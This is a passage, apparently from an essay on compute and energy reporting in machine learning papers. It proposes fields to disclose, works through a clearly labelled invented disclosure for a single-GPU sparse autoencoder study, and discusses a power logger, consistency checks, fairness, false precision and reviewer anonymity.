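| Peak memory for each experiment | See whether a smaller card would do | Print the software's own peak counter at the end of the run |
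| Disk use | Free up space before starting | Check the size of the project folder |
| Wall-clock time for each experiment | Plan a partial repeat, or notice a run that has gone wrong | Save the start and end times |
| Number of runs and seeds | Work out totals and judge how stable the result is | Count the runs behind the published results |
| Total GPU-hours | Set a budget for the whole project | Add up the log |
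| Exploratory hours | Budget for a new study of the same kind | Subtract the reported runs from the total |
| API models, tokens and cost | Budget for fees and estimate the compute behind them | Copy the provider's usage page |

NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review already ask for much of this. The main additions are peak memory as well as the card's capacity, the amount of compute used for exploratory work, and any outside models. The sizes of the language model and the SAE matter too, but authors normally give them with the method.

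Peak memory is easy to overstate. PyTorch keeps freed memory for reuse, so nvidia-smi can show more than the run required. PyTorch's counter of allocated memory is closer, but it leaves out some memory used by the driver and other libraries. To check whether a run fits in 16 GB, an author can cap PyTorch's memory at that amount and run a few steps at the full batch size. If the steps finish, reporting that the run fits in 16 GB is more useful to readers than reporting a measured peak.

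GPU-hours leave out the compute used by API models, but token counts allow a rough estimate of it. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* applies the forward-pass rule to all the tokens sent and received. The rule requires the number of parameters the model uses for each token, which companies rarely publish for closed models. The paper suggests 50 billion for the most capable closed models, based on an open model with similar benchmark scores, and describes the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

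### The extended set

| Field | What a reader can do with it | Cheapest way to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Owned or rented | See whether the hours had a price, and what it was | Copy the machine type and hourly price from the invoice |
| Software versions | Rule out a changed library when results differ | Save the package list and driver version |
| Batch size | Match the rounding, speed and memory use | Copy the setting from the script |
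| Energy, with the method | Compare the energy use of two methods | Use the logger below, or a plug-in meter |
| Region | Calculate emissions | Name the country or cloud zone |

A study that reports energy use should also name its hardware. Wegmeth, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Green Recommender Systems*, measured the electricity used by whole computers with a smart plug. Changing the hardware altered the carbon footprint of the same experiments by up to a factor of ten. If a study doesn't name its hardware, a reader could easily credit the method for low energy use that was due to an efficient computer.

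Chiu recommends five figures: total energy, carbon emissions, the grid's carbon intensity, PUE and region. The extended set keeps only energy and region, which are enough to work out a desktop's emissions.

In *Quantifying and Disclosing the Environmental Footprint of AI in Research*, Mozafari, Ma and colleagues (2026) also include water use and the emissions from making the hardware. Their online calculator grades each workload from A to E. In their example of a laboratory with one GPU, optimising the job reduced emissions from about 0.07 to 0.05 kilograms and raised the grade from C to B. For training, the grade depends on emissions per billion FLOP, so a study could double its computing and keep the same grade, or improve its grade by moving to a cleaner grid. The kilowatt-hours and the region are therefore more informative than the grade.

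### An invented specimen

The study in this disclosure is invented, as is the API model, but the GPU, the language model and the software exist.

> We ran all experiments on one NVIDIA RTX 4090 with 24 GB of memory. We ran Gemma-2-2B in BF16. We stored the SAE parameters in 32-bit precision and did the SAE matrix multiplications in BF16.

| Experiment | Runs | Time per run | Total | Peak memory |
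|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache layer-12 activations for 200 million tokens, stopping halfway through the model | 1 | 3 h | 3 h | 9.4 GB |
| Train SAEs with 32,768 features (4 sparsity levels, 3 seeds each) | 12 | 1.5 h | 18 h | 6.1 GB |
| Patch 26 layers at 60 tokens (400 prompts per run) | 3 | 3 h | 9 h | 11.8 GB |
| Evaluate the SAEs | 12 | 0.5 h | 6 h | 19.2 GB |

> The reported experiments took 36 GPU-hours. Exploratory runs took another 24: 17 for pilots (in which we tried nine learning rates), 4 for crashed jobs, and 3 for a caching run that we repeated after fixing a bug. The project used 60 GPU-hours in total. The cached activations took up 922 GB of disk space. We labelled 250 features per SAE with ExampleLM-mini (12 May 2026 version). This took 6,000 requests, with 9.0 million input tokens at $0.50 per million and 0.6 million output tokens at $3 per million, and cost $6.30. The rest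 of this statement is extended information. We own the computer, a desktop in Germany. We used PyTorch 2.9, CUDA 12.8 and NVIDIA driver 580, and our repository lists all other package versions. The batch size was 16 texts for caching, 4,096 tokens for SAE training, 32 prompts for patching and 16 texts for evaluation. We left the GPU's power limit at 450 W and read its power sensor once a second. The GPU averaged 300 W over the 60 hours, so it used 18 kWh. A smart plug measured 26 kWh for the whole computer over the same hours, including idle power.

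A student with a 16 GB card and nearly a terabyte of free disk space could repeat everything except the evaluation without changing the code. Repeating only the patching takes nine hours and requires no SAEs.

### Which figures a reader can check

A disclosure with this much detail contains several figures that depend on one another, so a reader can catch many mistakes without running anything.

- The times per run multiply out to 3, 18, 9 and 6 hours, which add up to 36. Adding the 24 exploratory hours gives 60.
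- Sixty hours at an average of 300 watts comes to 18 kilowatt-hours.
- The wall reading of 26 kilowatt-hours averages 433 watts. This leaves 133 watts for the rest of the computer, including losses in the power supply, which is plausible for a desktop.
- Saving 2,304 activations for each of 200 million tokens, at two bytes each, takes 922 GB.
- The fees are 9.0 × $0.50 plus 0.6 × $3, or $6.30.

The reader can also check the hours against the rules for estimating FLOP. Each SAE has about 151 million parameters, so training it on 200 million tokens takes 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Doing that in 1.5 hours requires about 34 trillion FLOP per second. The RTX 4090 has a 16-bit peak of about 165 trillion, so utilisation was 20%. The same method gives about 29% for caching. If either figure were 90%, the reader should suspect a wrong token count or missing hours.

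Exploratory hours are usually the hardest figure to check, but here the energy total gives a lower limit. With its power limit at 450 watts, the card needs at least 40 hours to use 18 kilowatt-hours, so the project must have used it for more than the 36 hours reported.

These checks can find inconsistencies, but they can't show that the figures are true. If the authors had calculated the 18 kilowatt-hours by multiplying 60 hours by an assumed 300 watts, the numbers would agree just as well. A study should therefore state how its energy figure was obtained.

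The token counts also allow a rough estimate of the labelling compute. A model with 50 billion parameters would use about 9.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to process 9.6 million tokens, nearly twice as much as the caching. A small API model would probably use much less, but the 60 GPU-hours would still not include that compute.

### A logger

The minute-by-minute log described earlier covers everything that happens on a card, including notebooks left open. A logger that launches each job is more convenient for filling in the table, because it writes a record for each run. In pseudocode:

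```
function log_run(name, command):
    start = current time
    write to log: name, "started", start, GPU model, driver version

    energy = 0              # watt-seconds
    peak_memory = 0         # bytes
    last = start

    job = launch(command)
    while job is running:
        wait 1 second
        now = current time
        power = read GPU power in watts
        memory = read GPU memory in use
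        energy = energy + power × (now − last)
        peak_memory = maximum of peak_memory and memory
        last = now

    end = current time
    write to log: name, "ended", end, exit status of job,
                  (end − start) in hours,
                  peak_memory, energy ÷ 3,600,000   # kWh
```

The logger runs as a separate program, so it still writes the second line if the job crashes. If the whole computer goes down, the first line still shows that a run began. Multiplying each reading by the time since the previous one keeps the total roughly right even when a reading is late.

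The memory figure covers the whole card, so it is too high if another program is using the GPU. It can also miss a peak that lasts less than a second. PyTorch's counter has neither problem, and a script can print it with one extra line. The power readings have the sensor errors described earlier.

### Burden and fairness

*Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) argues that recommendations for extensive reproducibility checks are well-intentioned but disadvantage researchers in the Global South and at teaching-focused institutions. Energy measurement could add to this problem. Mozafari and colleagues point out that researchers in small academic labs often lack permission to install monitoring software on shared clusters.

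The minimum set avoids most of this burden because it requires no extra experiments. An ordinary user can usually get the readings the logger uses, and a cluster's job records can supply the hours. CVPR estimates that the compulsory parts of its form take about 5 minutes and the section on compute for the main results another 10 to 15. It accepts estimates based on cloud bills, cluster logs or training time multiplied by the number of GPUs.

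Those times probably apply only to authors who already have the numbers. Three weeks before the form was due, CVPR acknowledged that some authors might not have time to gather detailed data. It let authors who couldn't or didn't want to report their compute submit an explanation instead. Authors who kept no log would struggle to reconstruct six months of runs before a deadline.

Wegmeth and colleagues examined the 47 full papers from a 2023 conference on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. Twenty-nine shared their code, but only 15 described their hardware. Naming a GPU takes much less work than preparing code for release, so effort alone doesn't explain why authors leave out such simple details.

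Small groups also have the most to gain from other people's disclosures. A laboratory with hundreds of GPUs can find out by trial and error whether a job fits, but a student paying by the hour may not be able to afford to try. *The Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem* (2026) proposes standardised reporting of compute and energy as one remedy for unequal access. It also proposes benchmark tracks for low-compute work and mandatory lightweight baselines, which would give small groups results to compare with their own.

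Carbon figures raise a separate fairness problem. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes climate awareness, which concerns AI's environmental impact, from resource awareness, which concerns who has the resources to take part in AI development. It warns that poorer countries face a "double penalty" because they lack both computing resources and clean electricity. By its estimates, the training run that emitted 8,930 tonnes in the United States would have emitted 750 in Sweden and 14,737 in India.

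At the same rates, the specimen's 26 kilowatt-hours would emit about 0.9 kilograms in Sweden and 18 in India. If papers gave only emissions, the same experiment would appear twenty times less efficient in India. Chiu proposes reporting energy alongside carbon and recalculating emissions for a common reference grid, which readers can do themselves from the kilowatt-hours.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues also propose the Climate and Resource Aware Machine Learning (CARAML) framework, with recommendations for individuals, conferences, companies and governments. They recommend that conferences extend their broader impact statements into comprehensive sustainability reports and provide tools for measuring the impact. Tools would help small groups, but a comprehensive report is too much to ask of a study that emitted ten kilograms. Their concern for people with few resources is also a reason to keep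 the energy fields optional for those people.

### False precision

A number with three or four digits looks measured even when it is based on a guess. *Green Recommender Systems* puts the average emissions of a paper that uses deep learning at 2,909 kilograms in its abstract and 3,297 in its introduction. The figures are 13% apart, so the last two digits of each are not meaningful. In the CVPR form's worked example, an author divides 1,000 hours by a 58.55% improvement and reports 17.0794 hours per percentage point.

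*Beyond State-of-the-Art* reports emissions of 2.49 kilograms under its abstract. Its training examples can account for only a small part of that, since a desktop drawing 500 watts for an hour would emit about 0.4 kilograms even on coal power. Most of the rest probably came from the language models used to review 5,285 conference papers. For closed models, the method for estimating emissions depends on a guessed parameter count, so even "roughly 2 to 3 kilograms" would be optimistically precise.

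*Towards Climate Awareness in NLP Research* (2022) warns that automated reporting tools "should not be trusted blindly". The error margins given for these tools also vary. In one place, Chiu's slides give ±20% for CodeCarbon, and in another they say available tools are within 20% to 30% of the true value.

In *Carbon Footprint Reporting Should Be Routine in Machine Learning Research*, Chiu asks the field to accept approximate estimates, noting in the slides that even imperfect data can reveal tenfold differences. This argument works well for comparing models of very different sizes, but it is weaker for two SAE designs that differ by 15%, because a 20% error could reverse their order.

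A rounded energy figure is enough for most studies. The specimen gives 26 kilowatt-hours because readers would have no use for another decimal place. An author who has only estimated the energy should write "about 20 kWh, estimated from rated power" or leave it out. Even when the energy is uncertain, the study should report the hours, which can be measured almost perfectly with a clock.

### Will reviewers mark down a small GPU?

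Some authors may worry that a reviewer who reads "one RTX 4090" will dismiss the work as too small. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* gives some grounds for this worry, arguing that demanding large experiments by default "creates a resource threshold for legitimacy".

A limited search found no study testing whether reviewers score papers lower because of modest hardware. The most direct test would send reviewers the same paper with different hardware statements. The closest evidence is about paper acceptance, not reviewer scores, and it has other explanations.

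That evidence comes from CVPR's compute form. *61. CVPR 2026 Recap* (2026), a blog post by an attendee, reports that acceptance "correlated strongly with a higher GPU count". The post gives no figures, and the search did not find the conference's own analysis. Reviewers never saw the forms, though they could have read about the hardware in the papers. The blogger's explanation is that more GPUs allow more experiments, which raises the chance that one works. Well-equipped groups may also have more experienced authors. The correlation could therefore exist even if no reviewer cared about the hardware.

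*Chasing Compute* examined GPU access and research outcomes in 5,889 papers on foundation models and surveyed 229 authors. All the papers had been accepted, so the sample can't show whether modest hardware contributed to other papers being rejected.

Many people who write and review papers have modest hardware. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 62% of the 229 researchers who answered the question had access to fewer than eight GPUs. Fifteen of the 229 had access to about 86% of all the GPUs counted. An NLP reviewer is therefore more likely to work with a few GPUs than with hundreds, but may still be unsympathetic to a single-GPU study.

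Leaving out the hardware also does little to hide the study's scale, since a reviewer can guess it from the size of the models. Including it can help the author answer requests for more work. If a reviewer of the specimen asked for three more seeds at each sparsity level, the author could reply that training and evaluating the 12 extra SAEs would take 24 GPU-hours, which is reasonable. A request that would take 2,000 GPU-hours is easier to refuse if the paper has already stated what hardware was available.

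Venues can also reward disclosure. CVPR created an award for detailed compute logs. DECaDE (2026), a research centre at the University of Surrey, announced that its researchers had won it for their paper TokenTrace. Authors with one GPU could compete for this award because it depends on the quality of their records.

### Anonymity in review

Many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, and a compute disclosure could give clues to who they are. Naming a common GPU such as the RTX 4090 reveals almost nothing, because thousands of researchers own one. The name of a university cluster can identify the institution, and a rare chip at a national computing centre may narrow the authors down to a few groups. In a small field, even the country and the topic together could be enough to identify them.

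Raw logs are more likely than the disclosure itself to reveal who wrote a paper. CVPR provides a program for authors who submit logs from Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs. The program replaces names, email addresses, file paths, computer names and code repository addresses, but leaves the performance figures unchanged. CVPR also tells authors to check the result before uploading it. The logger above records none of this identifying information unless the author puts it in the name of a run.

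CVPR avoided the problem in review by not showing the form to reviewers. Its pages differ on who can see the answers, as the guidelines mention a separate Compute Reporting Committee, while a later clarification says that only the program chairs can see them.

Readers of the paper need the answers too, so it would be better to include the minimum set in the submitted paper and add identifying details after acceptance. The submitted version of the specimen could include everything except "in Germany" and the repository's address. A group using a university cluster could write "one A100 with 80 GB on an internal cluster", which satisfies NeurIPS's request for the type of worker, and name the cluster in the final version.
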